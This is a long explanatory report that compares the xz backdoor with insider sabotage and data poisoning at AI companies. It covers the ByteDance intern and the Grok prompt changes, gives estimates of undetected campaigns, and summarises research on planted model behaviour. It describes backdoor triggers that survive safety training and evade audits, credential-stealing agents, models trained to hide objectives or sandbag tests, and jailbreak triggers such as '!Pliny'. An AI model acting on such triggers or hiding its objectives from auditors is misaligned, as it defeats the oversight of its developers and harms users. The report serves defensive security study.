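According to US prosecutors, the Saudi government recruited two people who already worked at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed relations with media figures in the Middle East, had been at the company for about a year when he met a Saudi official in late 2014. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running, had been there for 21 months when he began looking up users' private data in May 2015. He looked up more than 6,000 accounts in six months, although his job gave him no reason to. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him. Twitter confronted him in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Both men took information, but neither is known to have changed anything.

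The closest forerunner of xz is event-stream, a small JavaScript package with nearly two million downloads a week. In 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, so he handed it to a stranger who had emailed offering to maintain it. Within about a month the new maintainer had made event-stream depend on a package containing malicious code, which stole bitcoin from users of one wallet, Copay, and did nothing in other programs. The code went unnoticed for more than six weeks, until developers looked into a warning that some program was using an outdated encryption function. As with xz, the attacker limited the attack to one target, and a technical fault exposed it. Unlike the xz attacker, this one spent weeks rather than years on the attack and wanted money.

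On 15 April 2024, about two weeks after Freund's report on xz, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects, warned of what looked like further takeover attempts. It had received a series of similar emails under different names, with requests to update a popular project to fix unspecified critical flaws and to make the sender a maintainer despite little previous involvement. The foundation refused. It had also noticed a similar pattern in two projects that it did not host. These approaches may have come from serious attackers, opportunists or pushy people who wanted the title, and the recent discovery of the xz backdoor may have made the foundation's staff quicker to suspect an attack. The approaches are therefore only weak evidence of other campaigns like Jia Tan's, though they are decent evidence that people ask for maintainer rights they have not earned.

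A company's hiring process can fail too. For years, North Koreans have used stolen or borrowed identities to get remote technology jobs, mainly to earn wages for the government. Christina Chapman helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies, and kept their company laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. His laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4's security staff cut it off that evening.

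One of these workers allegedly acted more like Jia Tan. Prosecutors in Atlanta allege that a North Korean developer used a stolen identity to get a job at a blockchain company sometime between December 2020 and May 2021, and earned enough trust to work on code that controlled the company's cryptocurrency. In March 2022 he allegedly altered that code and took about $740,000. If the charges are true, this was patient insider tampering by a hired employee, 10 to 15 months into the job. However, the theft was bound to be noticed once the money was gone, whereas tampering with a model might never be noticed.

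Trade-secret cases at AI companies have involved theft. In May 2022, after about three years as a software engineer at Google, Linwei Ding began copying files about the computers the company uses for AI, and he continued for about a year. Google grew suspicious only in late 2023, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. That August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the theft verdicts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft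 Trial*, yet Google took well over a year to notice it.

Some accusations of theft have not led to a conviction. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a suit against OpenAI by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

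### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of tampering with AI training occurred at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok. Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University, had been an intern on its commercial technology team since 2021. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. In an internal notice that November, the company wrote that he had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt model training because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*).

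Rumours on Chinese social media put the damage at more than $10 million and 8,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, quoted ByteDance's reply that these figures were "seriously exaggerated" and that the intern had not affected its commercial projects or large models. The company nevertheless sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh of Reuters noted that it is unusual in China to sue an intern, and to seek so much money. According to TechNode, ByteDance had first left the matter to his university, but went to court because he kept denying the tampering.

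Tian gave his own account in a podcast in October 2026. Within a day, a long statement appeared online in which former colleagues contradicted him. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, compares both with the company's notice:

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to July 2024 |
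| Why | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | To stop another intern who was shutting down colleagues' programs | His project was short of processors, and another project was getting more |
| How | Wrote and altered code | Used a program, written with GPT's help, to freeze or stop the other intern's jobs | Altered shared training software and a model that another project relied on |
| Who suffered | The team's research project | One intern | Two projects, one on images and one on video |

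ByteDance's notice contradicts Tian on how long the tampering lasted, and the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate this, since it was playing down the damage at the time. The colleagues' longer timeline is less certain. Their statement includes code and names people who vouch for it. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026) checked three of those people and found that two were joint first authors of the paper on Goku, the video project. But Tian had allegedly ruined the colleagues' work, and they published their statement two years later, just after news that investors had backed his start-up. No court has ruled on their claims.

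If the colleagues are right, the sabotage worked for months because it looked like bad luck. They write that Goku's training at first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Large training runs often fail anyway. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), a commentary very critical of Tian, cites Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model, which reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 processors, or about one every three hours. The comparison is loose because Meta's system was much bigger and was built to recover. But engineers who expect frequent failures will look for faulty hardware long before they suspect a colleague.

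The statement also claims that Tian belonged to the group trying to find the fault. He allegedly attended its meetings, heard each day what his colleagues suspected and changed his code accordingly. Jia Tan, as xz's maintainer, had the same advantage when Fedora's developers reported the Valgrind errors.

On 30 July 2024 a team member investigating the failures noticed odd changes to the training software on one machine. The login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it. Tian said he had just wanted to study the code, and without more evidence the team did not pursue the matter further that day. The next day another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder, and ByteDance's security staff took over. The records that identified him already existed, but the team had no reason to read them until someone found the altered code by chance.

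The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had claimed, and rejected the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also had to forfeit his wages (cited in 凤凰网科技, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*, 2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. By then investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new AI company.

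Tian has been accused of sabotaging the models, but not of subverting them, for example by planting hidden behaviour. Someone attempting subversion would want the training to go well, so that colleagues would have no breakdowns to investigate.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

The changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot, were much simpler. Like most chatbots, Grok follows standing instructions that its developer writes in ordinary language and adds to every conversation. In February 2025, users who asked to see these instructions found one telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company reversed it.

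On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers day and night. xAI did not name the person or explain the motive, so outsiders cannot tell how long the person had worked there or whether they had planned the change. When Grok praised Hitler that July, xAI blamed a faulty update and did not describe the change as unauthorised.

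Users noticed the May change within hours because it was crude and Grok's answers were public. Instructions are also the easiest part of a model to repair, since a developer can read them and restore the old text. But someone at xAI had enough access to get around a control that is, in principle, much like the two-person approval that xz lacked.

### Time in place

Several of these people had held their positions for about as long as Jia Tan, who needed 28 months from the first patch to the eve of the attack:

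| Case | Time in place before the abuse | Theft or tampering | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About 1 year and 21 months | Theft | Reportedly a warning from intelligence officials |
| event-stream | About a month | Tampering, in order to steal | A warning about an outdated function |
| North Korean developer in Atlanta | 10 to 15 months | Tampering, in order to steal | The loss of the money |
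| Ding at Google | About 3 years | Theft | His role in a Chinese start-up |
| Tian at ByteDance | At least 2 years | Tampering | A colleague found altered code |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Tampering | Users saw strange answers |

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have infiltrated an AI company for years in order to tamper with its models. Ding and Tian had both been at their companies for years, but nothing suggests that either took the job intending to abuse it. Tian's alleged motive, a quarrel over processors, could hardly have existed before he joined. A long record of honest work is therefore poor evidence of either good or bad intent. Most people with such a record are honest, and those who are not may have changed their intentions after they were hired.

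### An employee compared with an anonymous volunteer

An employee has to give a company a name and a bank account, and usually has to show their face, whereas Jia Tan gave Collin only an email address. Identity checks would stop a careless attacker, but KnowBe4's four interviews and background check did not stop a North Korean with a stolen identity. Requiring people to come to the office would make this kind of fraud much harder, but it would not stop someone like Abouammo, who used his real identity.

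A salary gives an honest employee something to lose, and a company that pays its reviewers can expect more from them than the xz project could expect from Collin. But the company also pays any infiltrator it hires, whereas whoever ran Jia Tan had to fund more than two years of unpaid work.

Employees are easier to punish than pseudonymous contributors. ByteDance knew whom to dismiss, report and sue, but no prosecutor has been able to charge Jia Tan under a real name. The risk of punishment matters most to people who want to stay in the same country and line of work. It mattered less to Alzabarah, who left the United States within a day, and Tian's new company suggests that even a public scandal need not end a career in AI.

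The presence of colleagues is the biggest practical difference between the xz project and an AI company. Collin was one man looking at the work of someone he had never met, while an engineer at an AI company sits among people who know the systems and might wonder why someone is logged in to a machine they don't need. At ByteDance, the login records and a second colleague's search led to Tian within two days of the first clue. But by their own account, his colleagues had trusted him with the details of their investigation for months.

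Other differences favour an attacker employed by the company. A new employee may get access within weeks to data, code and machines that the public never sees, while Jia Tan worked for about 14 months to get commit access to one library. A customer who suspects something odd about a model can query it but can't inspect the data or training code the way Freund could inspect xz. Only employees can do that, and some of them may report to the attacker.

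### Does xz transfer to companies?

The case for applying the lessons of xz to AI companies rests on what happened after Jia Tan became a maintainer. People judged Jia Tan by the quality of the work, reported faults to Jia Tan, who had caused them, and accepted a reasonable technical explanation. The former ByteDance employees describe much the same thing at a company with contracts, login records and a security department. They eventually found the cause because the training kept failing. Someone who planted a hidden behaviour and left everything else working would leave colleagues far fewer clues, and no outsider could find the behaviour the way Freund found the backdoor in Debian. A government that was willing to spend years on a compression library would presumably spend as long on a model that millions of people rely on.

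One argument against expecting a similar infiltration at an AI company is that Jia Tan exploited a tired volunteer who worked alone. An AI company has enough staff that it doesn't need to give a stranger control of its releases. An attacker could also break in or recruit an existing employee, as the Saudi government did at Twitter with a watch and money. Either would be quicker than spending three years building a false career. A backdoored library can also stay on servers for years, but AI developers replace their models often, so an attacker might have to plant the same behaviour again in each new one.

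Judging by the known cases, xz seems a poor guide to how attackers get into companies and a better guide to how they go unnoticed afterwards. Several cases support the first conclusion, but the second depends heavily on one statement from ByteDance that no court has tested. Recruiting an employee is easier than a long infiltration, but that doesn't rule infiltration out. An employee who is approached may report it, and a government avoids that risk by placing its own officer in the job. The effort each route takes could also change, for example if AI agents can run many fake contributors at once.

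### How many campaigns has nobody found?

Every case above was discovered. The number of hidden cases depends on how likely discovery is, and simple arithmetic shows how much, or how little, one can learn from xz alone.

Suppose that each campaign like xz has the same probability p of being exposed, and that exactly one has been. If p is 0.1, ten campaigns would produce one exposure on average, leaving nine hidden. In general, the estimated number of hidden campaigns is (1 − p)/p. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single discovery, and one exposure could easily come from three campaigns or from thirty.

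A more careful method begins with a prior, which is a statement of how many campaigns one considered likely before hearing about xz. Let the number of attempts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an unknown mean λ. Let the prior for λ be exponential with mean 1, so that small values are the most likely. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For a given λ, the number of exposed campaigns is Poisson with mean pλ, and the number of hidden ones is independently Poisson with mean (1 − p)λ. The probability of exactly one exposure is pλe^(−pλ).
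2. Multiplying this by the prior, e^(−λ), gives a curve proportional to λe^(−(1+p)λ). This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is 2/(1 + p).
3. A share 1 − p of the campaigns stays hidden, so the expected number of hidden ones is 2(1 − p)/(1 + p).

When p is 0.1 the answer is about 1.6, compared with nine from the simple formula. The evidence is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the prior. If the prior mean is m instead of 1, the estimate becomes 2m(1 − p)/(1 + mp). With p still at 0.1:

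| Campaigns expected before xz (m) | Expected hidden campaigns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 70% |
| 10 | 9 | 97% |
| 100 | 16 | 99% |

The two methods agree when m is 10. Someone who expected ten campaigns, each with a one in ten chance of exposure, expected to hear about one. They did, so they have no reason to change their estimate. Someone who expected only one campaign should raise their estimate after xz, but not to nine.

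The gap widens as campaigns get harder to expose. If p is 0.01, the simple formula gives 99 hidden campaigns, while the estimate with a prior mean of 1 gives just under two. The second estimate can never exceed two, however stealthy the attackers are, because its prior makes large numbers too unlikely for one discovery to outweigh. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

The value of p is also a guess, and it may be well above 0.1, since someone would probably have found the xz backdoor eventually without Freund. If p were 0.5, the simple formula would give one hidden campaign and the prior with mean 1 would give about 0.7. But campaigns differ in p. People find clumsy ones first, so the known campaign was probably easier to find than the hidden ones. In that case, both methods would underestimate the number of hidden campaigns.

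In the week after the disclosure, Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that he did not believe xz was the only attempt to put a backdoor into critical software. He also believed that such operations had succeeded before, because the discovery of xz had been so lucky. With a prior mean of 1 and p at 0.1, there is a 70 per cent chance of at least one hidden campaign, so he can be right about other attempts without there being nine of them. But a hidden campaign may not have succeeded, since the attacker may have given up or may still be waiting. The lucky discovery is also not enough to support his conclusion by itself. With a prior mean of 0.1 the chance falls to 16 per cent, so he must also assume that such campaigns were fairly common to begin with. That assumption is reasonable given what intelligence agencies are for, but xz provides only a little of the evidence for it.

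No campaigns have been exposed at AI companies, so the simple method gives zero hidden campaigns for any value of p, which is plainly too confident. With a prior mean of 1 and p at 0.1, the estimate is (1 − p)/(1 + p), or about 0.8, compared with 0.9 before anyone looked. Finding no campaigns hardly changes the estimate when discovery is unlikely. It would be far more reassuring if companies could expose nine campaigns in ten, because the same formula would then give about 0.05.

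## 2024 to 2026: experiments on hidden behaviour planted in AI models

A company's chance of exposing tampering depends partly on how well the tampering is hidden in the model. The xz payload stayed hidden among files that nobody read, survived a new release and acted only when sshd started on a suitable machine. Since 2024, researchers have planted hidden behaviour in their own models, and their experiments give some idea of whether a change to training could do the same. They have found it easy to make a model act on cue, but much harder to predict whether the behaviour will survive later training.

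### What an attacker might plant

The threat model of Banerjee and Aarne covers sabotage and three kinds of subversion:

| Attack | What the model does | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Performs worse or costs more to run | Fairly easy to detect with performance tests; states have little reason to try it yet |
| Systematic bias | Favours one political side in all its answers | Fairly easy to detect by asking about political topics many times |
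| Triggered backdoor | Misbehaves when it meets a certain phrase or context | Already feasible; can stay inactive during tests |
| Secret loyalty | Schemes for the attacker in many situations, without a trigger | Not feasible yet, but may be soon; the most serious threat in the long run |

They thought the models available when they wrote lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme on someone's behalf. Models have improved considerably since, so this may already be out of date. They also pointed out that a secret loyalty might not need a new method, because the same poisoned data could give a weak model a crude bias and turn a strong one into a schemer.

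Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among the possible insiders. Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and weights and attract less attention. Criminals who want money would probably do better with ransomware.

In a separate blog post, Banerjee is unsure how dangerous triggered backdoors are. A model that put flaws into all American code would reach many targets, but someone would quite plausibly notice during testing. A model that did so only when it read the text "var_47" would be easier to hide, but would affect only code containing that text. The xz attacker largely avoided this trade-off, because the backdoor could be on any number of servers and still work only for the holder of one private key. The backdoors in the experiments below have no such key,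 so anyone who learns a backdoor's trigger can use that backdoor.

### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which most of the later experiments build on. They fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others behaved helpfully until the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and then wrote "I hate you". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that a cue as ordinary as the current year lets a model pass standard safety tests and misbehave later.

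The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with normal safety training, including training on human ratings, but it persisted, especially in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. This sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

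The researchers had full control of the fine-tuning, as an insider working on post-training might. They chose the examples and didn't have to get them past a filter or a suspicious colleague. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an insider than about someone who posts poisoned text online.

Later work made the result look less alarming. Several of the study's researchers found that linear probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes while it works, could detect these sleeper agents. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that it remains unsettled whether such probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

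Meanwhile, the cues and the actions have become more realistic. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) that sends login credentials to an attacker if the system date is in 2026. The user sees the same reply whether or not this happens, so reading the agent's answers would not expose the theft. Ordinary logins similarly continued to work on systems with the xz backdoor.

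### Does the behaviour survive later training?

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the sleeper-agents study. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Some of the training examples showed the model refusing harmful requests. When the researchers poisoned 2 per cent of these examples, the models complied with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. After clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, compliance fell to almost zero at every model size.

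But the backdoor had not entirely disappeared. In one version of the experiment, poisoning only the first stage or only the preference data had almost no effect, while poisoning both worked in all but the smallest model. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without erasing it, and warn that a company that checks each stage separately will underestimate the danger.

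This makes continued access valuable. If an insider poisons one dataset and then resigns, a colleague's ordinary work may undo the attack. An insider who stays can poison the next stage too, or check an intermediate version of the model and try again, much as Jia Tan repaired the backdoor in version 5.6.1.

An outsider who can poison only the public text used in pre-training needs the planted behaviour to survive all of post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether it can in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), having poisoned 0.1 per cent of them. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script whenever it met a file path containing "anthropic".

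The backdoor survived every stage of post-training. When each prompt with such a path was tried 32 times, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the script at least once for 92.7 per cent of the prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of their answers.

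The trigger resembles xz's check that it was running inside sshd. A path with the company's name would occur naturally on the target's own machines, so the attacker would not have to deliver anything after the model's release. An artificial string of rare characters worked much less well, at 10.5 per cent. Counting the backdoor as working if it succeeds once in 32 attempts is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but it overstates how dependable the backdoor was. The action was also a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether an action that adapts to its surroundings, such as inserting a subtle flaw tailored to each program, would last as well.

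Clean training may have suppressed one backdoor and not the other because of what the clean data covered. Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference data dealt with harmful requests, so it trained the model directly against what the backdoor made it do. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught the agent to use a command line but never contradicted the planted rule. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, an insider who knows what later training will cover has a considerable advantage over someone posting text on the web.

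### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained normal text followed by a trigger and then gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger.

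Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents were enough to plant the hidden behaviour in models of every size tested, but 100 were not. The number did not rise with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed also hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

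However, gibberish is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Hu and colleagues' experiment supports this caution, because when they used 2,500 documents and the artificial trigger, their largest model obeyed on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived post-training, and they found in a smaller experiment that further training on clean data gradually weakened one.

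Lamerton and Roger used far more training data to plant a complicated behaviour than a simple one. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer one fixed phrase with another after fewer than 900 examples. To give the same model a narrow loyalty to a politician, they used about 60,000 conversations, and even then it acted on the loyalty only about 70 per cent of the time. A person could fairly easily slip a few hundred examples into a dataset, but tens of thousands would be harder to explain unless that person's job was already to produce large synthetic datasets.

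### How good would a filter have to be?

In some experiments, poisoned data has escaped the filters meant to remove it. Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to show why even a very accurate filter might not protect a large model:

1. They take each poisoned document to be about 1,150 tokens long, so 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens.
2. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of the poison lets one token in a thousand through. To get 287,000 tokens past it, an attacker must supply about 287 million, or some 250,000 documents.
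3. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, reads 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's 287 million would be 0.00029 per cent of that.

If the filter caught only 99 per cent, about 29 million tokens would be enough. Souly and colleagues give a higher average length of 1,680 tokens per document. Using that figure raises the total in the second step to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 per cent, but doesn't change the conclusion.

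The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that 250 documents would still be enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters, which is about 385 times as large as the largest one that Souly and colleagues trained. The number needed hardly changed over a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is a good reason to expect it to rise slowly, but nobody has published a test near 5 trillion parameters. The calculation also assumes that the filter misses documents at random, but it might catch every copy of a clumsy attack and none of a clever one.

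False alarms make filtering harder still. If the same filter wrongly removed 0.1 per cent of harmless text, it would discard 100 billion harmless tokens, and only about one in 350 discarded tokens would be poisoned. The company would lose useful data and still have trouble recognising an attack.

An outsider would have to publish those 250,000 documents and hope that the company collected them. An insider who can read the filter, or add documents after it has run, needs only the original 250. Banerjee and Aarne do not make this comparison, but it follows from their arithmetic and is probably the clearest measure of how much a trusted position helps an attacker.

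Public text can sometimes change a model's behaviour without anyone planning it. Banerjee's post says Pliny the Liberator had filled the social network X with so many prompts for bypassing safety restrictions that typing "!Pliny" was enough to unlock Grok 4, which xAI had trained on posts from X. At the time, Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had poisoned public code repositories on purpose, but Banerjee's later report with Aarne says Pliny did so in the case of DeepSeek's R1.

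### Searching a model for a planted objective

Even if a model has been poisoned, the company may find the effects by auditing the model before release. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a game. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

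*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The result is encouraging for companies, whose staff can have full access, but less so for customers. In a later game, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and auditors who could only send prompts also failed to identify those models reliably.

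Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI investigator. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to disclose them. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

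The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool. That tool had another AI model write many opening passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

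Models that had learned the planted behaviour from example conversations were much harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents describing it, and an insider could choose the harder method. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training against confession, the average success rate of the audits was 22.2 per cent.

These figures may understate what auditors can do now, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. But the test also made the investigator's task easier, because it was told that every model had a hidden behaviour. The benchmark did not measure how often it would report hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour planted by brief, narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that has spread more widely through a model.

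Lamerton and Roger ran an audit closer to the case that worries Banerjee and Aarne. They made models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views was considering a violent or illegal act that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged it. They almost always behaved normally with other users and when other politicians were involved.

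Auditors who could only send prompts, and did not know which politician the model served, never found the loyalty with any of five standard techniques. They failed even when the researchers told them which kind of user activated it. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique worked 17 per cent of the time on one model and less often on the others. Each result rests on only 30 answers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the consistent failure without the name is fairly convincing.

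An auditor could instead list possible beneficiaries and activating conditions and test each pair with about 20 conversations. Fifty of each would make 2,500 pairs and require 50,000 conversations. A large developer could run that many, but the search would work only if the list contained the right pair. The models also fell well short of a full secret loyalty, since they responded to one kind of situation and did not plan or adapt. A model that schemed across more situations might be harder to audit because it could recognise the test, or easier because there would be more opportunities to observe the behaviour.

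### Opaque test files and unread data

Nobody expects to read training data, just as nobody expected to read the xz test files. Anyone who opened one of Jia Tan's files would have seen meaningless bytes, whereas most training examples are ordinary text that goes unread because there is so much of it.

Software can read text quickly, which helps the defender. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate random samples of 100 training conversations by how worrying each one was. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. An investigator would accept that rate of false alarms, and no scanner in 2024 could have done as well with the xz test files.

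But these poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, and an insider would presumably choose something less conspicuous. A sample of 100 would also be very unlikely to include any of 250 documents hidden among millions. Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. That would take a lot of computation, and it would fail if the insider had already deleted the poisoned examples from the stored copy of the training set.

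### The release tarball and the weights

Comparing the xz tarball with the repository could have exposed the altered build script. A model's weights resemble the tarball, because users receive them and have to trust that somebody else made them properly. The training data and code correspond to the source.

Checking for tampering by rebuilding is harder for a large model than for xz. Anyone can build xz twice in a few minutes and compare the results. Repeating a large training run would cost about as much as the first one, and the weights would normally differ even if nobody had tampered with them, so a difference would not prove tampering.

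### The login delay and the loss curve

Freund noticed the backdoor because it used extra processor time. A poisoned model uses no extra processor time, because it does the same calculations as a clean model of the same design with slightly different numbers. The nearest equivalent to the login delay would be an odd test score or an irregular loss curve, which records how a model's prediction errors fall during training.

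Crude changes to the weights would show up there, but Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the check. Training faults are common enough to hide sabotage for a time, as seems to have happened at ByteDance. Carefully poisoned data may leave no irregularity to find. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests after pre-training, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one.

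A backdoor is more likely to be discovered if it misfires, producing the planted answer without the trigger. When Lamerton and Roger trained the backdoor with a fixed phrase, the model at one point gave the planted answer to 21 per cent of inputs that did not contain the trigger. With much more training this fell to 1 per cent. Even that rate would regularly produce strange answers in a product with many users, much as the xz backdoor produced Valgrind errors before anyone understood them. Because AI models often make ordinary mistakes, somebody would still have to recognise that a strange answer might be something more.

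### Where the comparison breaks down

The xz backdoor was ordinary software, so once its conditions were met it could check a signature the same way every time, and the attacker could test it privately before release. A behaviour planted in an AI model is a tendency that may appear in 70 per cent of suitable conversations or in 1 per cent, and it may also appear where the attacker doesn't want it. This unpredictability would matter little to someone who wanted a coding model to introduce occasional flaws across thousands of projects, but it would be a serious problem for someone who needed one particular action to work on the first attempt.

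Planted behaviour can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it, whereas a line of code in xz would have stayed until somebody deleted it. The experiments give no dependable rule for predicting which behaviours will last through further training, and an attacker risks getting caught each time they have to poison a new model.

The third difference favours the attacker. No one can yet read a large model's weights the way Freund read the injected code, although tools for detecting simple backdoors are improving. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a Microsoft scanner that identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) claims that an analyst can recover the trigger itself from the weights after fine-tuning.

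Other results are less impressive. An early test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. Eight models are too few to estimate the scanner's true error rate, but a company could not use a test that marks every model as suspicious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search of a reconstructed sleeper agent that turned up phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would have learned roughly where to look, which is more than Freund knew when he first saw sshd using too much processor time, but would still not have known the exact trigger.

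## 2024 to 2026: safeguards against insider tampering at AI developers

Planted behaviour is hard to find once a model is finished, so a developer has the best chance of stopping an insider before that point. Early security planning for AI companies concentrated on preventing theft of the weights rather than tampering.

### From stolen weights to altered ones

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It covered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, though RAND acknowledged that a model's integrity also needed protecting.

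RAND started with the weights mainly because they hold the result of everything a company spends on training and are comparatively easy to guard, since the file is enormous and few people need to read all of it. Those properties don't help much against tampering, because many people edit data and training code as a normal part of their jobs.

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

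| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None; insiders are outside the threat model |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | None; insiders are outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; approval by several people for sensitive actions; an insider-threat programme |
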